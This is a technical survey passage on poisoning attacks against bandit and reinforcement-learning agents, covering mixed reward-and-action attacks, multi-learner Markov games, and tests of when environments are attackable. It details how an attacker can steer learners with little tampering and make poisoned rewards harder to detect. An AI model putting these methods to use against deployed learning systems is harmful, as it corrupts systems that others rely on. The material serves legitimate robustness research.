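Many rewards have natural limits, such as one click or none each time an article is shown. Suppose that every reward, true or poisoned, must lie between 0 and 1. In a bandit, this hardly restricts the attacker, who can make the target arm look best by setting the rewards of all other arms to zero, as long as the target arm sometimes gives a positive reward. With several states, setting the rewards of non-target actions to zero may not be enough, because a non-target action can lead to a state with high rewards later.

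Rangi and colleagues prove this with a small example. There are two states, A and B, and in each the learner can stay or move to the other. The reward for staying is 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, and the reward for moving is 1 from either state. An episode has two steps, and the attacker wants the learner always to stay. A learner that starts in A and follows this target policy gets a total reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The attacker can lower the reward for moving from 1 to 0, but a learner that moves to B and then stays there still gets 0.6, which is more than the target policy gives.

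Changing only actions fails too. When the learner tries to leave A, the attacker can allow the move, and the learner earns 1.6 by moving and then staying, or the attacker can replace the move with staying, and the learner earns 0.5. At best, the attacker can make trying to leave earn the same as staying, which gives the learner no reason to prefer staying, the target action. LCB-H needs to swap in an action worse than the target, and in A no action is worse than staying.

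The theorem assumes that the attacker never tampers with target actions. Rangi and colleagues justify this by the amount of tampering it would take, since a learner under a successful attack takes target actions almost all the time. But this applies only to states that the learner keeps visiting. Suppose every episode began in A and the attacker lowered the reward for staying in B from 0.6 to 0.4. Moving to B would then earn only 0.4 in total. A learner that had settled in A would never see B, so the change would require very little tampering. If half the episodes began in B, the same change would require 0.4 units of tampering in each of those, or about 200,000 units over a million episodes.

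The mixed attack succeeds wherever the episodes begin. When the learner in A chooses to move, the environment receives "stay", so the learner remains in A and gets a reward of zero. Its total for the episode is then at most 0.25 instead of 0.5. In general, departing from the target policy lowers the learner's expected total by exactly the target action's mean reward in that state. It doesn't affect later states, because the environment receives the target action either way. The attacker therefore needs only the target policy and the lowest permitted reward, and doesn't have to estimate any rewards, transitions or future values.

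Let $R_{\min}$ be the smallest average reward that any target action pays. Each departure adds at least $R_{\min}$ to the learner's regret, so the number of departures is at most the regret divided by $R_{\min}$. In the example $R_{\min}$ is 0.25, and a regret of 1,000 allows at most 4,000 departures. Each departure costs the attacker one replaced action and a change of at most 1 in the reward. Rangi and colleagues consider learners whose regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is of order $\sqrt{K}H^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant that depends on the algorithm. Leaving out logarithms, the attack cost is then at most of order

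$$\frac{\sqrt{K}\,H^{\alpha}}{R_{\min}}.$$

The attacker applies the same rule at every step, so the poisoned environment never changes. The learner therefore needs only an ordinary regret guarantee, not the small dynamic regret that LCB-H requires.

An attack that works on every learner with regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes must make changes that add up to at least order $\sqrt{K}$. Rangi and colleagues base their argument on BARBAR-RL, an algorithm that other researchers designed to withstand tampering. If the attacker's changes add up to $C$, the algorithm's regret, measured in true rewards, is at most of order $\sqrt{K}+C^2$. Leaving out constants, changes totaling 100 over a million episodes could raise the regret to about 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000, or 0.011 per episode. The learner would still earn almost as much as the truly best policy, so it could not be following a clearly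 worse target policy most of the time. The bound rules out success until the changes total about 1,000, which is $\sqrt{K}$. Attacks on particular algorithms may need smaller changes.

Knowing the environment would still help the attacker make its tampering look less suspicious. Rangi and colleagues describe an informed version of the mixed attack that reports a reward slightly below the target action's average. In state A, the learner would see 0.15 instead of 0 after trying to move. But in this attack, the knowledge doesn't make departures rarer. Each one now adds only 0.1 to the learner's regret, so a regret of 1,000 allows up to 10,000 departures.

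The power to replace actions is considerable on its own, because under the mixed attack the environment receives only target actions from the first step, whether or not the learner has learned anything. The learner learns from the zero rewards to choose those actions itself, so the attacker intervenes less and less often, and the behavior can continue after the attack ends. The learner also gets no practice in states that the target policy never visits, so if every episode began in A, it would never learn what to do in B.

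### A penalty large enough for any environment

If the attacker can report rewards of any size, it doesn't need to replace actions. Suppose the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker reports a reward of $-H$ for every non-target action, where $H$ is the length of an episode. After one such action, the learner can earn at most $H-1$ in the rest of the episode, so it ends up with $-1$ or less. The target policy never earns less than 0. This holds for any transitions and any rewards within the range, so the attacker needs to know only the range and $H$. In the example with A and B, moving would now earn $-2+0.6=-1.4$. The attacker needs to know more about the environment only if it wants to find a smaller penalty that still works.

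Liu and Lai (2023) point out that such an attack is easy to detect because the poisoned rewards fall outside the range of the true ones. A news site with episodes of 10 steps would find records of minus 10 clicks. A simple filter that replaced negative rewards with zero could defeat the attack. In the example, it would turn the penalty of $-2$ back into zero, and the learner would again move from A to B.

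The zeros of the mixed attack would pass this filter, but they could reveal the attack in other ways. A site's editors might wonder why a popular article got no clicks in hundreds of showings. They could also compare the articles the algorithm chose with the ones readers saw.

Rangi and colleagues propose a less crude penalty for unbounded rewards. The attacker estimates the average rewards but still ignores the transitions. When the learner takes a non-target action at step $h$, it receives

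$$r'=R_{\text{low}}(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))-\varepsilon-(H-h)\,G.$$

$R_{\text{low}}$ is the lowest plausible average reward for the target action, and $\varepsilon$ is the margin. $G$ is the gap between the highest and the lowest average reward that any action in any state could plausibly have. The last term makes the penalty large enough to outweigh the difference in later rewards, even if the non-target action leads to the best rewards in the whole environment for the rest of the episode and the target action leads to the worst.

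With perfect reward estimates and a margin of 0.1, the reward for moving from A to B becomes $0.25-0.1-(1-0.25)=-0.6$. An attacker who knew the transitions could report $-0.2$. Since the true reward is 1, not knowing the transitions increases the change in reward from 1.2 to 1.6. The difference grows with episode length. With 10 steps, the reported reward at the first step would be $-6.6$, compared with $-3$ for the informed attacker.

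The attacker also needs a known range for the average rewards, which stands in for the estimates of actions that the learner has never tried. Actions it has tried only a few times also inflate the penalty. For a million episodes in this example and a noise level of 0.5, the margin of error after one observation is about 4, several times the largest true average. Even so, the total change to the rewards is at most of order

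$$\sqrt{K}\,H^{\alpha+1}\,\frac{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\log(KHSA)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. Compared with the informed attack, not knowing the environment adds a factor of about $\sqrt{\log K}$, which grows very slowly.

U2 also poisons rewards without limits, but its attacker estimates the transitions too, and the theorem requires a long series of learners for that estimate. The attack of Rangi and colleagues works on a single learner, but its penalties stay larger than necessary however long it runs, while U2 can bring its penalties arbitrarily close to the informed attacker's.

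The proof is somewhat doubtful because it relies on an ordinary regret guarantee even though the penalties drift as the estimates improve. The proof for the mixed attack avoids this problem. Rangi and colleagues report no experiments that might resolve the doubt.

### Several learners in one environment

Liu and Lai extend the mixed attack to several learners. In one of their examples, three robots collect empty cans in a city, and the number of cans a robot finds depends on how many of the others are searching at the same time. Researchers model such situations as Markov games. At each step, all $m$ learners see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. The joint action $\mathbf a=(a_1,\dots,a_m)$ determines the probability of each next state and the average reward $R_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a)$ of each learner $i$. The learners' rewards can agree or conflict in any way, so the learners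 may cooperate or compete.

The target policy now prescribes an action for every learner in every state. Attack loss counts the times each learner departs from that policy. Attack cost is the number of replaced actions plus the changes to rewards, summed over all learners.

With several learners, it is no longer enough to say that the attacker makes the target policy the best one, because what is best for one learner depends on what the others do. Game theory replaces the best policy with an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the learners choose independently and none can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. If $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except learner $i$, this means

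$$\max_{\pi_i'}V_{i,1}^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}(s)=V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s)\quad\text{for every learner } i \text{ and initial state } s.$$

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the learners may also coordinate through a shared random signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. No learner can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and follow its own policy while the others obey it. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but not the other way round. Many algorithms for several learners are guaranteed only to come close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, so an attacker must account for every such equilibrium.

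A game from Liu and Lai's proofs shows why making the target policy one of several equilibria is not enough. Two learners can each cooperate or defect, and both receive the same reward: 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does, and 0.1 if both defect. Suppose the attacker wants both to defect, and gives a learner zero whenever it cooperates and the other defects. Both defecting is now a Nash equilibrium, because a learner that switched alone would get 0 instead of 0.1. But both cooperating is still an equilibrium, because a learner that defected alone would get 0.5 instead of 1, so the learners could settle there and never defect.

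Liu and Lai therefore require the target policy to be the only Nash equilibrium in the poisoned environment. They also require that no policy that avoids the target actions altogether comes within $\varepsilon$ of being a coarse correlated equilibrium. Otherwise an algorithm that finds only approximate equilibria might settle on such a policy.

### Where an informed attacker still fails

The same game proves Liu and Lai's Theorem 1, which states that action poisoning alone can fail even if the attacker knows everything about the environment. The attacker's target, "defect, defect", gives a reward of 0.1, the lowest in the game, so redirecting the other joint actions cannot make them give less. To make the target look better than an alternative by $\varepsilon$, the attacker must sometimes replace it with something that gives a higher reward. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, this means substituting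 "cooperate, cooperate" in at least one of every 18 rounds in which both learners choose to defect. The attack cost then grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Theorem 2 says the same of reward poisoning when poisoned rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Its example has two steps. The learners begin in state 1 and go on to state 2 or state 3. If both defect at the first step, they reach state 2 with probability 0.9, and otherwise they reach state 3 with probability 0.9. The attacker again wants both to defect everywhere, which pays each of them 0.2 in state 1, 0.1 in state 2 and 0.9 in state 3. The target policy is therefore worth

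$$0.2+0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.38$$

to each learner. A learner that cooperates at the first step and defects at the second expects $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.9=0.82$ from the second step alone. Even if the attacker cuts its first reward to zero, it is better off than under the target policy.

To fix this, the attacker has to change the rewards of target actions. It could, for example, lower the reward for both defecting in state 3 from 0.9 to just under 0.35. The target policy would then be worth about 0.325 to each learner, slightly more than the 0.325 or less that a learner could get by cooperating first. But learners that follow the target policy still reach state 3 in one episode out of ten, so the attacker would have to keep making this change. For two learners, the changes would add up to about 110,000 units over a million episodes and ten times as much over ten million. This example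 is more robust than the one with A and B because learners keep reaching the state whose reward causes the problem even when they follow the target policy.

Both theorems cover attacks whose rule depends only on the current state, step and joint action. They show that an attacker limited to one kind of tampering fails for some combinations of environment and target policy, not for most. Liu and Lai also give conditions under which an informed attacker can succeed with only one kind.

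Action poisoning requires that every state and step have a joint action that is worse for every learner than the target joint action. When any learner departs from its target action, the attacker sends the environment either this bad joint action or the target. With two learners, it sends the bad one with probability 25% if one departs and 50% if both do, so each learner can lower the risk by returning to its target action, whatever the other does. The bound on the amount of tampering also requires the harm from the bad joint action at each step to be at least as large as the sum of the greatest harms at all later steps.

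For reward poisoning within limits, the target action's reward at step $h$ must exceed $H-h$ times the spread between the highest and lowest average rewards in the game. This leaves room to push non-target rewards low enough without going below zero. At the first of 10 steps, a target reward of 0.9 would be enough only if all average rewards in the game differed by less than 0.1. Liu and Lai acknowledge that both conditions may be too strict to hold in practice, and an attacker who doesn't know the environment cannot check them.

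### The mixed attack on several learners

In the mixed attack, the attacker treats each learner separately. If learner $i$ chooses its target action, the attacker leaves its action and reward alone. If it chooses anything else, the attacker replaces the action with the target action and sets learner $i$'s reward to zero.

The environment therefore always receives the target joint action, and one learner's choice cannot affect the others' rewards or the next state. In effect, the attacker has split the game into $m$ separate problems, one for each learner. At every step, a learner either takes the target action and gets the usual reward or takes another action and gets nothing. The target action is better whatever the others do, so no other equilibrium remains in the states that the learners visit. In the game with three states, a learner that cooperates at the first step now loses 0.2 and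 is no more likely to reach state 3 than before.

The attacker estimates nothing, and the learners can use any algorithm with low regret. Regret here compares each learner's results with those of the best single policy it could have used against what the others actually did. Let $W_i^k(\pi')$ be the total reward that learner $i$ can expect in episode $k$ if it follows policy $\pi'$ and the others behave as they actually did. If the learner's own policy in that episode is $\pi_i^k$, its regret is

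$$\text{Reg}_i(K)=\max_{\pi'}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(W_i^k(\pi')-W_i^k(\pi_i^k)\Big).$$

Each departure costs learner $i$ at least $R_{\min}$, now the smallest average reward that any learner gets when all take their target actions. If $\mathcal R(T)$ bounds every learner's regret over $T=KH$ steps, no learner departs more than $\mathcal R(T)/R_{\min}$ times on average. Adding up all the learners gives the bounds in Theorem 8:

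$$\mathbb E[\text{Loss}]\le\frac{m\,\mathcal R(T)}{R_{\min}},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{Cost}]\le\frac{2m\,\mathcal R(T)}{R_{\min}}.$$

The cost bound is twice the loss bound because each departure from the target policy adds at most two units to the attack's cost, one for the replaced action and one for the changed reward. In the game with three states, $R_{\min}$ is 0.1. If each learner's regret is at most 1,000, the learners together depart from the target policy at most 20,000 times on average, and the attack's cost is at most 40,000 units.

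The table compares the mixed attack with attacks that use only one kind of tampering. $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest amount by which the bad joint action is worse than the target for any learner, and $\eta$ is the margin of the reward attack.

| What the attacker changes | What the attacker must know | Main condition | Bound on loss | Bound on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Environment and target policy | Some joint action is worse than the target for all learners | $2m^2\mathcal R(T)/\Delta_{\min}$ | $2m^3\mathcal R(T)/\Delta_{\min}$ |
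| Rewards, within limits | Environment and target policy | Target rewards are large compared with the spread of all rewards | $m\mathcal R(T)/\eta$ | $m^2\mathcal R(T)/\eta$ |
| Both | Target policy | Target actions pay every learner more than zero | $m\mathcal R(T)/R_{\min}$ | $2m\mathcal R(T)/R_{\min}$ |

With ten learners and equal margins, the cost bound for action poisoning is 100 times that for the mixed attack, and the bound for reward poisoning is five times as large. The mixed attack has a lower bound because it interferes only with the learner that has departed, while the other two may have to interfere with every learner whenever one departs. These are upper bounds, so the actual costs may be closer together.

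The one remaining condition is that target actions have rewards above zero. If a target action's reward is zero, a learner that departs from it also gets zero and has no reason to return. If the reward is very small, the learner has little reason to return, and the bounds become large. This matters most to an attacker who wants to harm the learners, because the policies that harm them most may be those that give them almost no reward. Raising the rewards of those target actions would solve the problem, but the attacker would have to keep doing it for as long as the attack lasted.

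Liu and Lai tested the three attacks on the three-state game over 10 million episodes. The learners used V-learning, in which each learner keeps a value for every state and runs a separate bandit algorithm in each, using only its own actions and rewards. When the target was for both learners to defect in every state, the mixed attack's cost and loss grew more slowly than the number of steps, while the cost and loss of the two simpler attacks grew in proportion to the number of steps. Liu and Lai then chose an easier target, in which the learners cooperate in states 1 and 2 and defect only in state 3. This target meets the conditions for both simpler attacks, and all three attacks succeeded.

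### An attacker who must first find the target policy

The mixed attack needs almost no information about the environment, but it needs a target policy, and an attacker may know only what it wants to gain. Suppose the attacker wants the first of the three can-collecting robots to collect as much as possible. A robot earns 1.1 on average if it searches alone and 0.5 if all three search, so the attacker would probably like the other two to wait. But searching drains the battery with a probability of 0.3 per step by day and 0.7 by night. An attacker who doesn't know these numbers can't tell whether to send the robot out at night.

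Liu and Lai let this attacker explore first. For the first $\tau$ episodes, the attacker chooses every learner's action and reports a reward of 1 to all of them, whatever they tried to do. Because all actions look equally good to the learners, they form no preference that the attacker would later have to undo. Meanwhile, the attacker does its own reinforcement learning, observing its reward $r_{\dagger}$ after each step.

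For every state $s$, step $h$ and joint action $\mathbf a$, the attacker keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the value to itself:

$$\overline Q_h(s,\mathbf a)=\min\{\hat R_{\dagger}+\hat P\,\overline V_{h+1}+B(N),\,H\},\qquad \underline Q_h(s,\mathbf a)=\max\{\hat R_{\dagger}+\hat P\,\underline V_{h+1}-B(N),\,0\}.$$

Here $\hat R_{\dagger}$ is the average of the attacker's own rewards so far, $\hat P\,\overline V_{h+1}$ and $\hat P\,\underline V_{h+1}$ average the estimates for the next state over the observed transitions, and $B(N)$ is a margin of error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ observations. In each episode the attacker plays the joint actions with the highest optimistic values. At the end, it keeps the policy for which the two estimates were closest, allowing for uncertainty about how often each initial state occurs.

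This attacker doesn't need U2's coin flips, because it chooses the learners' actions itself and can try whatever it wants to know about. With high probability, the policy it finds falls short of the best one by at most

$$2H^2S\sqrt{\frac{2A\log(2SAH\tau/\delta)}{\tau}}$$

per episode, where $\delta$ controls the probability of failure. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about four times as many episodes. $A$ is the number of joint actions, which multiplies with each additional learner. Three robots with two actions each have 8 joint actions, but ten learners with five actions each have almost 10 million. The mixed attack with a given target policy avoids this problem, because it never has to compare joint actions.

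After exploring, the attacker uses the mixed attack to teach the learners the policy it has found. Theorem 9 bounds the result for learners that use V-learning. Leaving out everything except the number of episodes, loss and cost are at most of order

$$\text{Loss}:\ \tau+\sqrt K+\frac{K}{\sqrt\tau},\qquad \text{Cost}:\ \tau+\sqrt K.$$

The loss is the attacker's shortfall in its own rewards. The first term in each bound comes from the exploration, and the $\sqrt K$ terms come from the learners' departures during the attack itself. The last term in the loss comes from the learned target policy being slightly suboptimal, so the attacker loses a little in every later episode.

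If an attacker explores for only 1,000 of a million episodes, the last term is about 32,000. Exploring for 100,000 episodes reduces that term to about 3,200, but the exploration itself then adds 100,000. The best compromise is a $\tau$ of about $K^{2/3}$, or 10,000 episodes, where the exploration and the imperfect policy each add about 10,000.

An attacker who already knew the right target policy would face bounds of order $\sqrt K$, or 1,000 over a million episodes. Ignoring constants, not knowing the target therefore raises the bound about tenfold. The ratio is $K^{1/6}$, so it would reach 100 only after a trillion episodes. Both attackers' average cost per episode still tends to zero.

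Liu and Lai do not prove that an uninformed attacker has to tamper this much. Ordinary reinforcement learners often reach a regret of order $\sqrt K$ by collecting reward while they explore, instead of exploring first. An attacker might be able to do something similar, but the learners under attack would then face a target policy that kept changing.

Switching from exploration to attack changes the poisoned environment partway through training, which may be a problem for some learners. This is probably why Theorem 9 covers only V-learning, while Theorem 8 covers any learner with low regret. The exploration would also be hard to hide, because for thousands of episodes every learner would receive the highest possible reward at every step and its actions would not affect what happened.

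In their simulation with the three robots, Liu and Lai tested two attack goals in turn, maximizing the first robot's rewards and minimizing those of the other two. The simulation had eight states, depending on which batteries were low, and each episode had six steps. Across 10 million episodes, the attacker who had to find the target policy did almost as well as the one who was given it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee such a good result. With $\tau = K^{2/3}$ (about 46,000 episodes) and $\delta = 0.05$, the full bound on the learned policy's shortfall is about 55 units per episode, although the attacker's reward can't exceed 7 in any episode. But the environment is very small, with only 384 combinations of state, joint action and step to explore. It also doesn't test the weak point of the mixed attack, because even the least rewarding action gives a robot an average reward of 0.2.

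### Attackers with less power and more information

In other attacks on several learners, the attacker has less power to tamper but more information. Liu and Lai mention earlier work on "game redesign", in which a designer changes a game's rewards so that the players usually choose a target joint action. The total change is small, but the designer has to know the whole game in advance.

In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023), the attacker has all of the learners' training data and can edit the recorded rewards before training begins. The attacker doesn't know the learners' algorithm and assumes only that no learner will choose an action if another is better regardless of what the other learners do. The attacker therefore edits the rewards so that each learner's target action is better than its alternatives whatever the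 others do. Standard software can find the smallest changes that achieve this. Unless the data contains every joint action in every state, the attacker cannot steer some learners.

For some datasets, the number of rewards this attack must change grows exponentially with the number of learners. In Wu and colleagues' worst case, the attacker has to change a reward for each of the $n$ learners and each combination of the others' actions. If every learner has $A$ actions and the data contain each joint action once, this takes $nA^{n-1}$ changes per state and step. With two actions each, that is 5,120 changes for 10 learners and more than 10 million for 20. The dataset also grows exponentially, because it has to contain every joint action.

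If each learner's regret stays the same, the bound for the mixed attack grows only in proportion to the number of learners. By replacing actions, the attacker makes the others' choices irrelevant to each learner, and has to tamper only when a departure actually happens. An attacker who can edit only stored rewards has to prepare in advance for every combination of the learners' choices.

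## Are there environments in which an attacker without knowledge must fail?

An attacker who can poison only rewards may fail even with full knowledge of the environment, as Rangi and colleagues showed in a two-state environment. An attacker who starts with no knowledge must also fail there, but not because of ignorance. Ignorance causes a failure only if an informed attacker could succeed in the same environment with little poisoning. Researchers now have tests that identify many environments where every attack that uses little poisoning fails. The evidence that ignorance alone can make an attacker fail comes mainly from one artificial family of bandits.

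An environment and target policy are attackable if, for every no-regret learner, some attack succeeds. An attack succeeds if the learner follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of steps and the attack's total change grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$. An environment is therefore intrinsically robust if even one no-regret learner resists every such attack. Other learners in the same environment may still be easy to steer.

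### Why shared features can protect a learner

In an ordinary bandit, a false reward for one arm doesn't affect the learner's estimates for the others. In a linear bandit, each arm $a$ has a list of known features $x_a$, and its average reward is $x_a^{\top}\theta$, the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight. All arms share the same weights $\theta$. The learner estimates these weights, so a false reward for one arm also changes its estimates for the others.

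Suppose a news site assumes that an article's clicks are proportional to its number of pictures. The target article has one picture and gets 0.2 clicks per showing, and a rival has two pictures and gets 0.4. If the attacker deletes clicks until the rival averages 0.1, the site would estimate 0.05 clicks per picture from the rival's data. This also lowers its estimate for the target, and the rival still looks twice as good. To make the target look better, the attacker would have to convince the site that pictures reduce clicks, but the true clicks on the target contradict this.

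*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an example with three arms and two features. The target has features (0, 1), the second arm (1, 2) and the third arm (−1, 2). Both weights are 1, so the arms give average rewards of 1, 3 and 1. An attacker who leaves the target's rewards alone cannot change the second weight, but can make the first appear to be any number $\alpha$. The second arm then appears to give $2+\alpha$ and the third $2-\alpha$. These add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, at least twice the target's reward. Without the third arm, the attacker could choose $\alpha=-2$, and the second arm would appear to give a reward of 0, less than the target's 1.

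The attacker could also tamper with the target's rewards, but changing only a small fraction of them would not be enough. Suppose such an attack made LinUCB, the linear version of UCB, pull the target in almost every round. LinUCB would then receive about $T$ rewards from the target, most of them unaltered, so it would estimate the second weight almost correctly. One of the other arms would then look better, and LinUCB would pull that arm instead.

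LinUCB resists poisoning because it uses the features, not because it has a special defense. A site that ignored the features and ran plain UCB on three separate arms would also be a no-regret learner, but Liu and Shroff's attack could steer it with a total change proportional to $\log T$.

Wang and colleagues turn the example into a general test. An informed attacker looks for false weights that leave the target's reward unchanged and make it higher than every other arm's by a margin $\varepsilon$. Wang and colleagues prove that the environment is attackable if and only if the largest possible $\varepsilon$ is positive. In the example with three arms, the best choice is $\alpha=0$, which makes both other arms appear to have a reward of 2, so the largest $\varepsilon$ is −1 and the environment is not attackable. An ordinary bandit is always attackable, because each arm has its own feature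 and the attacker can lower its reward separately.

An attacker who doesn't know the weights can collect rewards from the target arm, use them to judge whether the environment is attackable, and then lower the rewards of the other arms. Wang and colleagues prove that this works against LinUCB and Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to tolerate corrupted rewards, in every attackable linear bandit. Against these two learners, an attacker who doesn't know the weights therefore succeeds wherever one who knows them could.

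### A test for environments with several states

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the test to linear Markov decision processes, or linear MDPs, where features determine the transitions as well as the rewards. Each state and action has $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$, and at step $h$

$$r_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\theta_h,\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,P_h^{(i)}(s').$$

The second equation means that every action leads to a mixture of the same $d$ basic distributions over next states, weighted by the action's features. An environment with finitely many states and actions is a special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

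An informed attacker looks for false reward weights $\theta_h^{\dagger}$ that solve

$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon^*=\max_{\varepsilon,\,\theta^{\dagger}}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad
& Q_{\theta^{\dagger}}(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))\ge \varepsilon+Q_{\theta^{\dagger}}(s,a) && \text{for every non-target action } a,\\
& \phi(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))^{\top}\theta_h^{\dagger}=\phi(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))^{\top}\theta_h,\\
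& \|\theta_h^{\dagger}\|_2\le\sqrt d .
\end{aligned}$$

The first two constraints apply at every step $h$ to every state $s$ that the target policy can reach at that step. The first makes the target action better than any alternative by at least $\varepsilon$, taking later rewards into account. The second leaves the rewards of target actions unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to intervene when the learner takes them. The third limits the size of the false rewards. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it if the numbers of states and actions are finite. By Theorem 4.2, the environment is attackable with respect to the target policy if and only if $\varepsilon^*>0$.

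Rangi and colleagues' two-state example shows how the constraints work together. If episodes can begin in either state, the second constraint fixes the reward for staying in each state. Moving from A to B is then worth 0.6 even if the attacker cuts the reward for moving to zero, while staying in A is worth only 0.5, so $\varepsilon^*=-0.1$. If every episode begins in A, the constraint no longer covers B. Cutting the rewards in B to zero then raises $\varepsilon^*$ to 0.25, which makes the environment attackable.

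These figures assume that false rewards stay between 0 and 1. The limit $\|\theta_h^{\dagger}\|_2\le\sqrt d$ alone would allow a reward of −1 for moving, which is enough for the attack to succeed wherever episodes begin. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that a cap $\Delta$ on each change can replace the third constraint. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, which has a discount factor $\gamma$, the result is $\varepsilon^*=\frac{2}{1+\gamma}(\Delta-\Delta_3)$, where $\Delta_3$ is the critical cap they had already found.

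If $\varepsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker reports rewards according to the false weights whenever the learner departs from the target policy. These weights also match the true rewards of target actions, so the learner sees a consistent environment in which each departure lowers its return by at least $\varepsilon^*$. A no-regret learner departs only rarely, and the attacker changes the reward by a limited amount each time. However, the program computes each action's value by assuming that the learner follows the target policy afterwards. It does not require the target action to be best in states that the target policy never visits, so the proof seems to need a further argument for learners that depart twice in one episode.

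To prove the other direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, an algorithm that estimates Q-values from features and adds a bonus for features that are rare in its data. Suppose an attack whose tampering grows more slowly than $T$ made the algorithm follow the target policy in almost every episode. Its data would then include every action on the target's path a number of times proportional to $T$, so its value estimates for those actions would approach the true values despite the tampering. In any episode where it chose the target policy, it would also have to rank the target actions first. Its estimates would then provide false weights that satisfy all three constraints with a margin of at least zero, apart from a vanishing error. This is impossible if $\varepsilon^*$ is negative. For $\varepsilon^*=0$, the argument covers only attacks of the kind the program describes.

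The paper describes the learner as standard, but the proof uses a modified version of LSVI-UCB. The usual algorithm pulls its estimates towards zero with a constant strength of 1. The proof increases this strength to $4HS\sqrt{dt}$ in episode $t$, where $S$ is the number of states, to keep the weights within the size limit. With 10 states, 10 steps and 4 features, the pull outweighs the data for the first 640,000 episodes. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the modified algorithm is still a no-regret learner, but it would learn slowly.

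The result also depends on the exact target. An attacker who accepts several actions in some states may succeed even when the original target is unachievable. If the acceptable policies all visit the same states, one program can search them together. Otherwise, the attacker has to test them one by one.

### When only an informed attacker succeeds

In a combinatorial bandit, the learner chooses a set of basic arms in each round and sees the outcome of each arm in the set. A navigation service, for example, chooses a route, and each road on the route is a basic arm with its own travel time. The number of possible sets can grow exponentially with the number of basic arms, so an attack whose cost grows more slowly than $T$ could still be useless because it would take far too long to start working. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues,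 2023) therefore calls an environment attackable only if the attack works after a number of rounds that is polynomial in the number of basic arms.

The attacker makes every basic arm outside the target set look as bad as possible and leaves the arms in the target set unchanged. The environment is attackable if this makes the target set strictly the best, and unattackable if another set is still strictly better. Suppose each road can take between 0 and 1 hour, and the target route has three roads that take 0.9 hours each. A rival route with two other roads can never appear to take more than 2 hours, so it always beats the target's 2.7. In simulations on a network with 1,892 nodes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, when the target route was unattackable, the amount of tampering grew in proportion to the number of rounds, and the learner hardly ever took the target route.

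The attack itself needs no knowledge of the environment, but an attacker who has a choice of target sets may need to know which one can win. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case with $n$ target sets, where any of them would satisfy the attacker. Each target set contains two basic arms, $a_j$ and $b_j$. All the $b$ arms have an average outcome of $1-\varepsilon$. One of the $a$ arms averages 1, and the others average $1-2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the learner's options are:

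| Option | Basic arms the learner sees | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The right target set | $a_i$ and $b_i$ | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| Each wrong target set | $a_j$ and $b_j$ | 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 |
| Fixed option | None | 1.8 |
| Blocking set | All the $b$ arms | $0.9n+0.9$ |

An informed attacker reports an outcome of zero for every $b$ arm except $b_i$. This lowers the blocking set's value to 1.8, which makes the right target set the best. The same attack on a wrong target set fails, because the fixed option has a higher value and has no basic arms to tamper with.

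An uninformed attacker has to find out which $a$ arm averages 1, and can see an $a$ arm only when the learner plays that arm's target set. The learner here is CUCB, a combinatorial version of UCB that caps each basic arm's optimistic estimate (its average plus the bonus) at 1. CUCB will play the first target set only after its optimistic estimates for all the other $b$ arms add up to no more than 0.1, because otherwise the blocking set looks better. It will play the second target set only after its estimate for $b_2$ has risen to at least 0.8, because otherwise the fixed option looks better.

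Until then, the learner can see $b_2$ only by playing the blocking set. Suppose it has made 1,000 observations of $b_2$, with an average of at most 0.1. The average has to reach about 0.7, which takes at least 2,000 more observations even if every new outcome is 1. Those plays also show the learner all the other $b$ arms, so when the attacker turns to the third target set, the learner has seen $b_3$ at least 3,000 times. Each new target set therefore at least triples the total. Trying 10 target sets takes at least $3^9$, or about 20,000, plays of the blocking set, and trying 20 takes more than a billion. With 40 target sets, an attacker who has tried 20 has only an even chance of having found the right one.

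Balasubramanian and colleagues give the number of extra observations as five times the earlier number when it should be twice, apparently because they dropped a factor of three when solving an inequality. With the correction, growth is slower but still exponential, so the conclusion holds for small $\varepsilon$.

The theorem describes how the attack scales as the number of target sets grows. If that number stays fixed, the search takes a long but limited time, so an attacker with enough rounds should eventually succeed. The proof also covers only CUCB and attackers who cannot replace actions. An attacker who can replace them could send each target set to the environment and observe the outcomes.

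Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that attacks on combinatorial bandits are difficult in practice because attackers rarely know the environment. Their other results partly contradict this. When the learner ranks items in a list, or chooses the lowest-weight network that connects a set of points, rivals can at best tie with the target once the attacker makes everything else look as bad as possible. An attacker can therefore pick almost any target without knowing the environment. When the learner chooses routes, some targets are unattainable, and they do not know how an uninformed attacker would fare.

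They also show that reinforcement learning with known transitions is a combinatorial bandit in which each state-action pair is a basic arm and each policy is a set of these arms. But they do not turn their hard example into a Markov decision process, so it remains open whether a reward-poisoning attacker in reinforcement learning can fail in the same way for lack of knowledge.

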